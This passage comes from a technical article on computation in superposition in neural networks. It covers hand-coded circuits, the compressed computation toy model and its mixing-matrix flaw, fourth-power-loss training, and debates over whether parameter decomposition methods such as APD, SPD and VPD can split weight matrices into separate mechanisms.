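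The largest error comes from the idle circuits. An active circuit's signal leaks into idle circuits through the neurons they share. An idle circuit has no activations of its own, but its weights are still in the matrix, so in the next layer they process the leaked signal and pass some of it back to the active circuit as noise. This noise therefore depends on the total number of circuits T as well as on the number in use. It first reaches the active circuits in the second layer, so it doesn't occur in a toy model with a single layer of computation.

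If nothing suppressed it, the error would grow in every layer by a factor of about √(Td/D), where T is the number of small circuits, d is the width of each, and D is the width of the large network. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network. Linsefors and Bushnaq prevent this growth by requiring that inactive circuits not respond to small inputs. The ReLUs in an inactive circuit then output zero, so noise passes only through neurons that an active circuit also uses. With z circuits active, the error on an active circuit is about √(zT) × d/D in the second layer and increases slowly after that. The maximum number of circuits, again ignoring logarithms, is about D²/(z²d²).

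### A test with hand-coded weights

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) describes an attempt to build such a network. Each small circuit had four neurons per layer and rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in each of six layers, but only when an "on" signal was present. The researchers had first tried plain rotations, but a plain rotation passes small errors on without shrinking them, so the circuits couldn't suppress noise while idle. The "on" signal fixed this but took up two of the four neurons.

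With 1,000 neurons per layer, it was already hard to fit in about 500 circuits without noise overwhelming the computation in the first few layers. Failures usually occurred because noise switched on an idle circuit. The table compares this result with the theory when one circuit is active at a time. The two theoretical figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they give only a rough scale.

| Four-neuron circuits in layers of 1,000 neurons | Number |
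|---|---|
| Each circuit has its own neurons | 250 |
| Hand-coded network, near its limit | about 500 |
| Formula for computing, D²/d² | 62,500 |
| Formula for storing the circuits' activations without computing on them | about 9 trillion |

One of the researchers later said that the method works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At these sizes, that allows fewer than 250 circuits, no more than would fit without sharing neurons. If the same limit held at a width of 10,000, the network could hold 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 on separate neurons, so the advantage of sharing grows with width. Better error correction might also raise the limit. Still, the test suggests that heavy sharing is hard in networks of moderate size, which makes overlap less of a worry. If computing many independent things in superposition is that hard, trained networks may do less of it than the number of features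 in their activations would suggest.

### What a language model knows about Michael

People who expect a lot of computation in superposition often point to memorised facts. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has learned many facts about Michael Jordan and many about Michael Phelps. It can't fit them all into its representation of the word "Michael", which, judging by dictionaries of activations, holds perhaps 30 to 100 features at a time. So the model has to look facts up as it needs them. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" to get "basketball".

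That lookup is an AND of three features. Researchers generally assume that the model's layers of neurons perform such lookups. If GPT-2 has stored more facts than it has neurons, it has to compute more ANDs than it has neurons. Hänni and Mendel studied this task. If the model uses their solution, the facts about Jordan share some weights with the facts about Phelps, and there may be no component that holds only one of these facts.

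For some questions, a network can avoid the sharing. To check whether a first name and a surname belong together, it can give each first name a number and the matching surname the negative of that number, for instance 1 for Marie and −1 for Curie, 2 for Isaac and −2 for Newton. A correct pair adds up to zero, so two neurons, ReLU(sum) and ReLU(−sum), both stay at zero. For any other pair, one of them switches on. This works for any number of pairs, but only if no name belongs to two of them, so it fails for "Michael", which goes with both Jordan and Phelps. The result also doesn't identify the person, so the network can't use it to look up a sport.

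*Rotations in Superposition* speculates that a network could use one set of neurons for all the facts that share an answer. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris". The network would then have one general lookup where an observer might count hundreds of separate facts. Memorisation may also take only a few layers, which would give errors less opportunity to build up. Bushnaq adds that in his early decompositions of GPT-2 Small, a layer rarely had more rank-one pieces than neurons. If that holds up, facts are a weaker example of computation in superposition than they first appear, although a general "Paris" lookup would still have to recognise many different combinations of words.

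### The reply from counting

Bushnaq and Mendel drew an encouraging conclusion from their construction. Under the heading "There is no superposition in parameter space", *Circuits in Superposition* argues that a network cannot perform more distinct operations than it has parameters, because each operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify and the weights have to hold those bits. Braun and colleagues rely on this limit.

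In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower bound on the size of a network whose inputs and outputs are both in superposition. To compute m′ given functions, such as the ANDs of m′ chosen pairs of inputs, the network needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons.

For networks that never make errors, the proof only requires counting. Suppose a layer must compute 1,000 ANDs, each of two features from a list of 1,000. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 19 bits, and specifying all 1,000 takes about 19,000. Two networks of the same design that compute different lists of ANDs must have different weights, so the weights must hold at least that many bits. At 8 bits per weight, that comes to about 2,400 weights, which would fit in a square matrix for 49 neurons.

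Adler and Shavit extended the result to networks that make some errors. They showed that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, far fewer than they can represent. This bound holds for any type of neuron and any pattern of connections, because it concerns only the information in the weights. They also built networks that come close to the bound, computing m′ ANDs without error using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters.

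This result supports both sides. Functions can far outnumber neurons, so in theory a network could use each neuron for many functions, which is the premise of the worry. But the number of parameters has to grow slightly faster than the number of functions, so parameter space has enough dimensions, at least in large networks, for the mechanisms to pass the independence test.

### What counting cannot settle

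The bound counts bits, which does not by itself prevent mechanisms from outnumbering weights. If each weight in the example held 32 bits, 600 weights would be enough for the 1,000 ANDs by this count, but their 1,000 vectors in 600 dimensions could not be linearly independent. Specifying a pair takes more than 32 bits only when there are more than about 90,000 features to choose from. Noise probably stops networks from using every bit of every weight, but then the claim that mechanisms never outnumber parameters depends on the noise as well as on the proof.

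How many functions a layer computes also depends on what counts as a function. Hänni and Mendel's single layer with overlapping inputs has about √m neurons reading about √m dimensions, and so about m weights, ignoring logarithms. Yet one can read about m²/2 ANDs from its activations, far more than it has weights. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier one-layer version of this construction beats their bound, and point out that its inputs and outputs are not in superposition. The missing information is in the readouts, because one reads each AND by averaging its own list of neurons. A network that used the AND would have to store that list in later weights.

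Hänni and Mendel also proved that one can read every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random weights. Such a layer is untrained, so it would be odd to credit it with a mechanism for each AND. They conclude that finding a feature in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it. The counting argument should therefore count as mechanisms only the functions that later layers use, which are the ones that require parameters.

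Even if there are enough dimensions, independence says little about removal. Take two rank-one pieces of a matrix:

- A reads the direction (1, 0) and writes along (1, 0).
- B reads the direction (0.8, 0.6) and writes along (0, 1).

The write directions of A and B are at right angles, so A and B are also at right angles in parameter space. Suppose the network should need only A on the input (1, 0). B reads 0.8 from that input, so the matrix returns (1, 0.8). Without B, the matrix returns (1, 0). No two pieces could do better on the independence test, but removing B still changes the matrix's output on an input where only A should be needed.

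Removal depends on whether the *read* directions overlap, and having many parameters does not prevent that. Suppose each piece of a matrix has some input on which it reads something and all the other pieces read exactly zero. Then no read direction can be a weighted sum of the others, because a piece with such a direction would also read zero on its own input. The read directions are therefore linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the input has dimensions. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, but it can have at most 1,000 pieces that do not interfere with one another at all. If it has more, some of them will pick up signals meant for others.

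Removal can still work if a later step absorbs the unwanted signal, as the bias and the ReLU did for the pentagon. Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction depends on this. Neurons that serve only idle circuits stay at zero with or without those circuits' weights. Removing the weights changes the result only at neurons that an active circuit shares with idle ones, because these neurons let the idle circuits' noise through.

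Removing all the idle circuits at once would make the active circuit more accurate, but removing only some of them could make it less accurate, because the remaining errors may no longer cancel. The noise estimate assumes that these small errors have random signs and mostly cancel. If 250 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.01, the total is typically about 0.16. Removing only those that subtract leaves about 125, which add up to about 1.25, more than a signal of size 1.

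## Whether the toy models contained computation in superposition

Theorists have built networks by hand in which mechanisms share neurons and weights. To learn how parameter decomposition handles this sharing, researchers also need a trained network that has it and is small enough to understand fully. The compressed computation task was meant to provide one. Later work traced the trained network's apparent success to a flaw in the set-up. A change to the training then produced a network that probably does compute in superposition.

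### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

The input is a list of 100 numbers. Each is nonzero with a small probability p, in which case it takes a random value between −1 and 1. For each number x, the network has to return x + ReLU(x), so 0.6 should give 1.2 and −0.6 should give −0.6.

A fixed matrix W_E first assigns each input a random direction of length 1 in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its result to it. The transpose W_Eᵀ then reads off the 100 outputs, each along the direction of its own input. Training changes only the neurons' input weights W_in and output weights W_out:

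ŷ = W_Eᵀ ( W_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x) )

The first term, W_E x, is the residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons unchanged. It is meant to supply the x in the target, leaving the neurons to compute the 100 ReLUs.

A naive solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored input adds x² to the loss when it is positive and nothing when it is negative, or 1/6 on average. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833 per active input. Braun and colleagues found that their trained network had a lower loss than this and used several neurons for each input. They chose a 1,000-dimensional stream because the network beat the naive solution at that width, whereas narrower streams caused more interference and worse results.

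The network was an attractive test because the right answer seemed clear in advance, with one component for each input, and because if 50 neurons really compute 100 functions, no method that treats neurons as the components can find those functions. Computation in superposition should depend strongly on the inputs being sparse, but Braun and colleagues suspected that their network's solution depended on sparsity too little. The experiments to check this were harder than they expected, so they used the separate name "compressed computation".

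### One component per input

APD decomposed the neurons' weights but not the embedding. It started with 130 components for the 100 inputs, because some components "die" during training, meaning that no input activates them any more. To compare the components with the network, Braun and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to each input's ReLU by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads that input by how strongly it writes to the matching output. For each input, APD found a component that used much the same neurons as the full network used for that input. It had therefore divided single neurons among several components.

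As in the pentagon, the components were somewhat too weak. Much of this weakness came from APD using a fixed number of components per batch. On some batches that number exceeded the number of active inputs, which favored spreading one input's computation over several components.

The researchers then ran the network with a random half of the components removed. The error rose only slightly when they kept the components for the active inputs, but rose a lot when they didn't. The errors fell into two clusters, however, because some components also contributed to the computation for a second input, so removing one increased the error whenever that input was active. Removing random halves is also a fairly mild test, since a harmful combination may be rare.

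In a two-layer version with 25 neurons in each layer, APD again found components that each handled a single input and spanned both layers. More components handled two inputs than in the one-layer version.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovers the true mechanisms in both networks, and in a deeper version that they couldn't decompose with APD in practice. The expected answer for these networks came from the task, whereas in the pentagon one can read the true mechanisms off the columns of W. It was still unclear how these networks' weights achieved their low loss.

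### What the residual connection added

The random directions in the residual stream are not quite orthogonal. In 1,000 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. If input 7 is active at full strength and its direction overlaps with input 3's by 0.03, the residual connection adds 0.03 to output 3, which should be zero. The neurons can reduce the loss by cancelling this error.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the whole set-up is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons, with no embedding and no residual connection, that has to learn

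y = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

M is the mixing matrix. Its diagonal is zero because every direction has length 1, and its other entries are the overlaps with their signs reversed. So the network had a second, unintended task.

A case with two inputs and one neuron shows how extra noise in the targets can lower the loss. Suppose one input is active at a time, with the value 1 or −1. Without mixing, the targets for the two positive cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The neuron can respond to only the first input, which gives squared errors of 0 and 1. Or it can respond to both inputs and write 0.5 to both outputs, which gives squared errors of 0.5 and 0.5. The average squared error is 0.5 either way.

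If M now has 0.2 in both off-diagonal places, the targets become (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). These are more alike, so a neuron that writes 0.6 to both outputs has a squared error of 0.32 in each case. When an input is −1, the target is (0, −0.2) or (−0.2, 0), the neuron stays at zero, and the error is 0.04. The total is 0.36, compared with 0.5 before. The loss has fallen even though the network gives the same output, (0.6, 0.6), for both inputs and so doesn't distinguish between them.

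Stronger mixing eventually stops helping, because the errors on negative inputs grow. In this example the total is lowest, at 0.33, when the off-diagonal entries are 1/3. At 0.6 it is back up to 0.44.

Bhagat and colleagues found the same pattern in the full-sized task. Their plain layer reproduced the original results when they trained it with the mixing matrix M, and replacing M with random matrices had a similar effect. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. Its advantage over the naive loss grew with the typical size of M's entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. The overlaps in a stream of 1,000 dimensions are also roughly that size, so by choosing the width at which the network did well, Braun and colleagues had probably chosen close to the amount of noise that helped it most.

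Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether noise helped only during training, by steering the network to a good solution that it could then keep. They trained a network with the mixing matrix and then continued its training on clean targets, and its loss went straight back to the naive level.

### Fifty directions for fifty neurons

The weights also depended on the mixing matrix, M. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only scales or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the two-input example, the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have eigenvalues 0.2 and −0.2. The single neuron read and wrote along (1, 1), the direction in which mixing strengthens the target.

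In the trained network, the neurons read from and write to directions that lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, and 50 neurons can cover 50 dimensions without superposition. Bhagat and colleagues multiplied each eigenvector by W_in and then W_out and compared the result with the original. About 50 eigenvectors kept their direction, and the similarity dropped sharply after that.

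Bhagat and colleagues also tried to construct suitable weights from M alone, without training. They used semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix by a product of two others, one of which has no negative entries. They used the non-negative factor as W_in, because the trained W_in had few negative entries. These weights gave a loss below the naive loss over a range of noise levels, and their loss varied with the noise much as the trained network's did. But their loss was higher than the trained network's, and they were less sparse than its weights, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. The naive loss of 0.0833 is also exact only for clean targets, and the researchers did not work out what a naive solution adapted to the noise would achieve.

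The components that APD and SPD found may still correctly describe how the original network shares neurons among inputs. On sparse inputs, that network does respond to all 100 inputs, at about 70% of the proper strength, and it combines several neurons for each. But this sharing isn't evidence that the network solved the task it was built for, so success on it is only weak evidence that APD and SPD would work on networks that do compute in superposition.

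### Why squared error could not reveal superposition

The low loss had to come from somewhere else. Without biases, a single positive input of strength x produces an output that is x times a fixed list of 100 numbers. Placed side by side, the lists for all 100 inputs form a table that should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each of the 50 neurons contributes one rank-one piece, so the table's rank is at most 50. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared differences between any table of rank 50 or less and the ideal one add up to at least 50.

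The naive solution reaches this limit because it gets 50 columns right and leaves 50 empty. So with clean targets and one active input at a time, no layer of 50 neurons without biases can achieve a lower squared error. Bhagat and colleagues report that networks trained on one active input at a time behave very much like those trained at p = 0.01 or below.

This strengthens their conclusion that the advantage came from the mixing matrix. It also shows that the loss was the wrong measure and that the errors have to be examined input by input. A network that spreads its errors evenly over 100 inputs can have the same squared error as one that ignores half of them, so failing to beat the naive loss doesn't rule out computation in superposition.

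### Training on the fourth power of the error

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that the target was ReLU(x). In their main experiments they also left out the embedding, so each input fed the 50 neurons directly. Removing the residual connection was not enough to produce computation in superposition, because the network trained on squared error learned half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest.

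Training on the average fourth power of the error made the difference, since this penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. With one neuron, two inputs and no mixing, ignoring one input still gives a total loss of 1 over the two positive cases. Writing 0.5 to both outputs now gives 4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.25, so sharing the neuron has a quarter of the loss.

The trained network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the errors across inputs by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the inputs have no error and the other half all have the same error, and it was 0.999 for the network trained on squared error. Training on the error raised to the power 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046. The fourth power is therefore not special, since all five exponents above 2 led to the same kind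 of solution.

When loss is measured by the fourth power of the error, the naive solution's loss is about 28 times the trained network's. Adding a constant offset to the outputs the naive solution ignores reduces this ratio only to about 26.

### A code of five to seven neurons

Most of this network's input weights are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. Each input has large weights to between five and seven neurons, which form its code, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. When an input is positive, the neurons in its code activate, and the ReLU sets the others to zero. The output weights then convert this pattern into a value at the corresponding output.

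A shared neuron can give the wrong output when two of its inputs are active together. If one input is 1 and the other is −1, the neuron receives 0.34 − 0.34 = 0 and stays off, although it should be on for the first input. If five neurons encode the first input, it loses about a fifth of its signal, whereas it would lose all of it with only one neuron.

Sharing neurons also causes leakage. If two codes of five neurons have one neuron in common, activating one input switches on a fifth of the other input's code. The network limits the resulting error by making all its outputs too small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied one input at a time over its whole range and found that every output had the shape of a ReLU but with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

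An experiment tested whether the code alone identifies an input by moving the activations that one input produced onto the neurons of another input's code. It covered every pair of inputs with codes of equal length, and the largest output always belonged to the input whose code was used.

The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the nearest thing to an inverse when a matrix has no exact one. Describing the network therefore takes only a list of which neurons belong to which code and three numbers: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. A network built from this description has a fourth-power loss 1.13 times that of the trained network.

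The table shows the results of other simplifications. Codes with "small overlaps" are ones the researchers adjusted so that pairs of inputs share few neurons.

| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | As trained | 1.00 |
| As trained | Pseudoinverse, put in afterwards | 1.15 |
| Retrained to suit a pseudoinverse | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
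| Trained network's codes, each weight fitted separately | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained network's codes, two values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Trained network's codes, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Designed codes, small overlaps, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Random codes, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |

The designed codes give every input five neurons and every neuron the same number of inputs. They work as well as the codes the network learned, so the choice of neurons for each input matters little as long as the overlaps stay small.

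The short description still doesn't fully account for the individual weights. Neurons that belong to more codes tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of the variation in the large weights. But when the researchers gave every neuron the same number of codes and fitted the weights separately, the weights still varied almost as much, and it isn't clear why.

The solution closely resembles the random codes that Hänni and Mendel had proposed in theory, although they considered ANDs of yes-or-no features. A similar network that Gibson trained in 2026 also learned such codes. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, Gibson's network has to indicate which inputs are active, with the same output value whatever their strength.

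### How good the solution is

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that their network "likely" performs computation in superposition. How convincing this is depends partly on how much error one accepts in a computation.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a formula for the least possible leakage. When F features share d dimensions and each is read at its full strength, the average squared leak from one feature into another is at least

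(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For 100 features and 50 neurons this is 0.0101, so a typical leak is about 0.1, or about 0.08 when outputs are at 81% of full strength. A single active input at full strength should therefore produce about 0.81 at its own output and errors of around 0.08 at each of the other 99. The squares of these errors add up to about as much as the square of the signal.

The network trained with fourth-power error has a higher squared error than the naive solution. Borobia and colleagues retrained both kinds of network at p = 0.01, five times each, without the residual connection. The mean squared error was 0.00119 with fourth-power training and 0.00083 with squared-error training. The second figure equals the naive solution's error, which is 0.0833 for each active input.

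Small errors on every input are better than large errors on half of them if a later step can ignore anything below a threshold. The small errors then do no harm, whereas no later step can restore an input that the network has ignored. Borobia and colleagues tested this by setting each input to 0 or 1 and counting an output as "on" when it passed a threshold. The network trained on the fourth power of the error identified the active inputs correctly in every trial with three inputs on, and in 84% of trials with four. The network trained on squared error identified a single active input only 49% of the time, as one would expect if it ignores half the inputs.

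They also calculated how evenly the features divide the available space. Each feature gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means it has a dimension to itself. The scores add up to 50. In the fourth-power networks, all the scores were between 0.48 and 0.52. In the squared-error networks, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.99.

This confirms that one kind of network keeps 100 features apart and the other doesn't. It is weaker evidence of computation, because the ReLU of 0 is 0 and the ReLU of 1 is 1, so a network could give the right answers on these inputs by just storing the features. A readout that skipped the ReLU did better with four inputs on, at 98.5%. The evidence that the network computes 100 ReLUs comes from the measurements that included negative inputs, where the outputs had the right shape.

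Low leakage also doesn't show that a network has learned anything, because random weights leak almost as little. In the fourth-power networks, the best possible linear readout comes within 0.1% of the theoretical minimum for the trained input weights and within 2% for random ones. Borobia and colleagues therefore also looked at how many features can be on before no linear rule can reliably detect the worst feature in each network. With 50 neurons and 100 features, the trained weights allow about four and random weights about three. With 400 neurons and 800 features, they allow about ten and eight. Training gives a modest advantage over random weights, and the relative advantage shrinks as the networks get wider.

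### What a decomposition of each network would test

Decomposing the original compressed computation network can show whether a method can divide neurons between components, but not whether it can handle computation in superposition. The two-layer version has the same embedding and residual connection, so its targets contain the same kind of unintended mixing, although Bhagat and colleagues examined only the one-layer version.

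The fourth-power network is a better test because its solution is largely known. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they will use it to check APD, SPD and other methods. A decomposition should recover the codes, and researchers could now see that a method had failed if it returned one component per input with the wrong neurons.

The difficulty varies across the network, though. When inputs feed the neurons directly, W_in splits into one removable column per input, as the pentagon's W does, even though the inputs share neurons.

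The output matrix is harder to split. One could divide it into 100 rows, one for each output, which would match the 100 functions. But every row picks up leakage from the active input, and no later step removes it. With one input active, removing the other 99 rows would delete errors whose squares add up to as much as the signal's. The result would be closer to the true ReLU but far from what the network outputs. Splitting the matrix into 50 pieces, one for each neuron, avoids this problem. When one input is active with a positive value, only its five to seven neurons are on, so removing the other pieces doesn't change the output. However, each remaining piece serves about 11 inputs. A method that requires removable pieces therefore favors whole neurons here, and researchers disagree about whether that would be a failure or the right answer.

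Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version with the original 1,000-dimensional embedding put back, and got the same codes, the same errors and nearly the same three numbers. With the embedding, a decomposition method has to find the inputs' directions itself, which is a fairer test of discovery. But 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, so each input still has a direction that reads it and no other input, and the input matrix can still be split cleanly.

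Inputs must overlap, whatever the read directions, only if they outnumber the dimensions they arrive in. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested this case, embedding 100 inputs in 50 dimensions. The errors were less even than before, but the ratio of their spread to their mean was 0.20, still far from the naive solution's value of 1. In a larger network, with 1,000 inputs in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the ratio was 0.06. They checked only this ratio and not the codes, so they call these results indications of superposition. Of the toy models, these networks most resemble the middle of a language model, where features already overlap when they reach a layer.

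Even these toy models leave out the difficulty posed by Hänni and Mendel's ANDs, which no single column of the input matrix W_in computes. Every function in this task depends on only one input, so we can trace it from a column of W_in through a few neurons to one output.

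## Whether a weight matrix is a sum of mechanisms that work alone

In the network trained on the fourth power of the error, the input matrix splits into one removable piece per function, but the output matrix does not. Parameter decomposition assumes that such splits exist in general. APD and SPD decompose the weights into a sum of components, θ = Σ_c θ_c, each of which should carry out its mechanism without the others. Stefan Heimersheim, who helped develop APD, calls this assumption weight linearity. He considers it crucial and unusual, and isn't sure it is true.

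Heimersheim grants that in the toy model of superposition and in one hand-coded network, the weight matrices are sums of mechanisms that work alone. He finds these examples unsatisfying because each weight belongs to a single component. *Circuits in Superposition* offers the best theoretical support, since it constructs a large network as a sum of small ones, but it warns that real networks probably don't work in quite this way. When Heimersheim raised his doubts, he knew of no trained network that worked this way.

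He also makes a comparison with transcoders, which might use 24,576 directions to describe a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights. Together, those directions would make up a much larger matrix than the original. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because transcoders don't try to preserve how the original network computes.

### Three features in a plane

Heimersheim's counterexample is a matrix that multiplies everything by five. It acts on two-dimensional activations in which the network represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

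M = 5I, v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The obvious split has one rank-one piece per feature, which reads the feature's direction and writes along the same direction at five times the strength. But these pieces add up to too much:

5v₁v₁ᵀ + 5v₂v₂ᵀ + 5v₃v₃ᵀ = 7.5I

Heimersheim could find no other split that made sense. The natural repair, shrinking each piece by a third, makes the pieces add up to 5I, but every feature then needs all three pieces, so the split doesn't separate the features. Given v₁, the first piece returns 3.33v₁ instead of 5v₁. The other two pieces each read −0.5 from v₁ and write (0.83, −1.44) and (0.83, 1.44), which add up to the missing 1.67v₁. Removing both makes the output a third too weak. Removing only the second piece gives (4.17, 1.44), which points 19 degrees away from v₁.

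Bushnaq answers that the matrix is one mechanism and should stay whole, and Heimersheim accepts this. A feature's share of the matrix would count as a separate mechanism if some change to the weights could remove it without affecting the other features. No such change exists, because the three directions add up to zero. Since v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃), any matrix that maps v₂ to 5v₂ and v₃ to 5v₃ must also map v₁ to 5v₁. The same argument applies if the matrix rotates the plane instead of stretching it.

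M has four entries, so if the plane held a hundred features, a description with one piece per feature would need a hundred pieces to specify four numbers.

A ReLU after the matrix changes the result, as it did for the pentagon's Wᵀ. If the three features instead pass through a matrix whose rows are v₁, v₂ and v₃, the input v₁ gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), and removing the second and third rows doesn't change that output. The features overlap as much as before, but here the three rows add up to the matrix and one can remove the unneeded ones. Bushnaq drew the same distinction in the comments on the post where he and his colleagues announced SPD. He said SPD leaves a matrix whole if the network really uses it as a single linear map, and usually splits it if it is followed by a nonlinear step that isn't always switched on.

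### Removing a mechanism without subtracting its weights

The argument that M is one mechanism relies on mechanistic faithfulness, which Heimersheim credits to Bushnaq. This requires that removing part of the decomposition have the same effect as some change to the original weights. A change to the activations would not be enough, because one can always compute the edited output and insert it.

This is a weaker demand than weight linearity. For a network with three mechanisms A, B and C, mechanistic faithfulness requires a setting of the weights for each combination one might keep: θ_ABC, θ_AB, θ_AC, θ_BC, θ_A, θ_B and θ_C. Weight linearity also requires these settings to add up:

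θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C

A single neuron can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose it has three inputs, one each for mechanisms A, B and C, with input weights of 1 and an output weight of 6. When only one input is active and it is positive, the output is six times that input. We can write the weights as (1, 1, 1; 6). Setting C's input weight to zero switches C off, so θ_AB is (1, 1, 0; 6) and θ_A is (1, 0, 0; 6). Such a setting exists for each of the seven non-empty combinations of mechanisms. But θ_A + θ_B + θ_C is (1, 1, 1; 18), because each mechanism needs the full output weight. If each gets a third of it, the sum is right, but A alone then doubles its input instead of multiplying it by six.

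Parameter decomposition can still describe this neuron if the output weight becomes a fourth component, (0, 0, 0; 6), which the network needs whenever any input is active. The four components add up to the original weights, and one can remove the unneeded input components in any combination. However, no component carries out a whole mechanism, because three of them each read one input and the fourth writes the output for all three.

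VPD requires both parameter faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness. To meet both, a decomposition has to give shared machinery its own components. In a large network, that machinery could be an entire output matrix.

### The output matrix that SPD left whole

When SPD decomposed the compressed computation network, it split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per input. Bushnaq and colleagues had not known whether the output matrix would contain 100 mechanisms, one for each function, or a single mechanism that returned the whole layer's result to the residual stream. APD had found 100 components, but SPD found 50 subcomponents in the output matrix. A single active input made many of them causally important, so the researchers treat all 50 as one component of rank 50. In the two-layer version, they treat the corresponding component as spanning both layers' output matrices.

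"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" suggests that APD was wrong here because its limit k on the number of components was badly chosen. SPD's components match the original network's use of its neurons more closely than APD's do and, unlike some of APD's, they don't partly serve a second input.

SPD can also produce the split by function if the importance loss has too large a coefficient. The output matrix then breaks into roughly one piece per input, but many pieces keep some importance for other inputs. The importance values also fall well below 1, and the decomposed network reproduces the original less accurately.

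A critic commenting on the announcement thought that SPD had missed the interesting part, because it revealed nothing about how the output matrix turns the activations of 50 neurons into 100 results. Separating the inputs is easy, since the input matrix takes only 100 of them from a space of 1,000 dimensions. The critic suspected that SPD can find an exact set of independent directions if there is one, and otherwise returns the whole matrix. The critic also argued that if several computations use the same weights, we should expect the components to add up to *more* than the weights.

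Bushnaq replied that superposition doesn't work this way in any general framework he has managed to devise. In his view, circuits interfere because one circuit's weights respond to another's activations, but each circuit still has its own vector, and the vectors add up to the network. He expects this to hold mainly for input matrices, because he had learned from a faulty construction of his own how much noise comes from writing each circuit's result back separately.

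Invented but plausible numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose 100 inputs share 50 neurons. Each input uses five neurons, each neuron serves ten inputs, and no two inputs share more than one neuron. The output piece for an input averages its five neurons and writes the result along that input's direction. When only one input is active, at full strength, its own piece writes 1. Each of its five neurons also serves nine other inputs, so 45 other pieces each write 0.2. If the directions are nearly orthogonal, this noise has a combined length of √(45 × 0.2²), or about 1.34, which is larger than the signal of 1.

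If each neuron instead writes along its own direction, the 50 neurons use only 50 of the 1,000 dimensions, and their full pattern of activity reaches the residual stream. The next layer can read its inputs from this pattern and remove the leakage with its own ReLUs. The output matrix then copies the neurons' activity into the residual stream in the same way for every function.

This defence works better for deep networks than for the toy model. The toy task requires a separate answer for each input straight after the output matrix, so no later layer can separate the results or remove noise. The critic raised a similar worry about language models, in which the residual stream carries every layer's output to the final predictions along a path with no further neurons.

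The critic also asked what evidence there was about noise in real models, and suspected that training arranges features so that their interference helps. Bushnaq agreed that the arrangement would matter but denied that interference between circuits could be helpful in general. If it were, he said, that would be strong evidence that superposition was the wrong description of the network. He also said that SPD can find more pieces than the larger of a matrix's two dimensions. He had found far more in an early decomposition of a tiny language model, though he called the result very preliminary and conceded that none of the paper's toy models directly showed it.

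Bushnaq and colleagues later applied VPD to a small language model. In the second layer, they found 97 subcomponents in use in the matrix that writes the attention heads' results back to the residual stream. All six matrices in that layer together use only about 19 subcomponents per token on average, so most of the 97 are idle at a typical position, and the matrix is not a single block that is always on. This is some evidence about output matrices, but this matrix writes the output of attention, and the dispute was about the output of a layer of neurons.

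### One component per word pair

The two also discussed a harder case, in which a language model knows more word pairs, such as "New York", than its residual stream has dimensions. When a pair occurs, the stream contains one direction for the first word plus another for the second, and a layer of neurons has to write a particular vector for that pair. The critic said that GPT-2 stores known pairs in this way and asked whether each component of the input matrix should respond to one pair or could respond to several. Bushnaq said he would have to think about the details, but his first guess was one component per pair, responding to that pair alone.

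For example, suppose the piece for "New York" adds 1 to its output when the first word is "New" and 1 when the second word is "York". Its output is 2 for "New York" and 1 for "New Orleans". If it feeds a neuron with a bias of −1, the bias cancels the output from the partial match.

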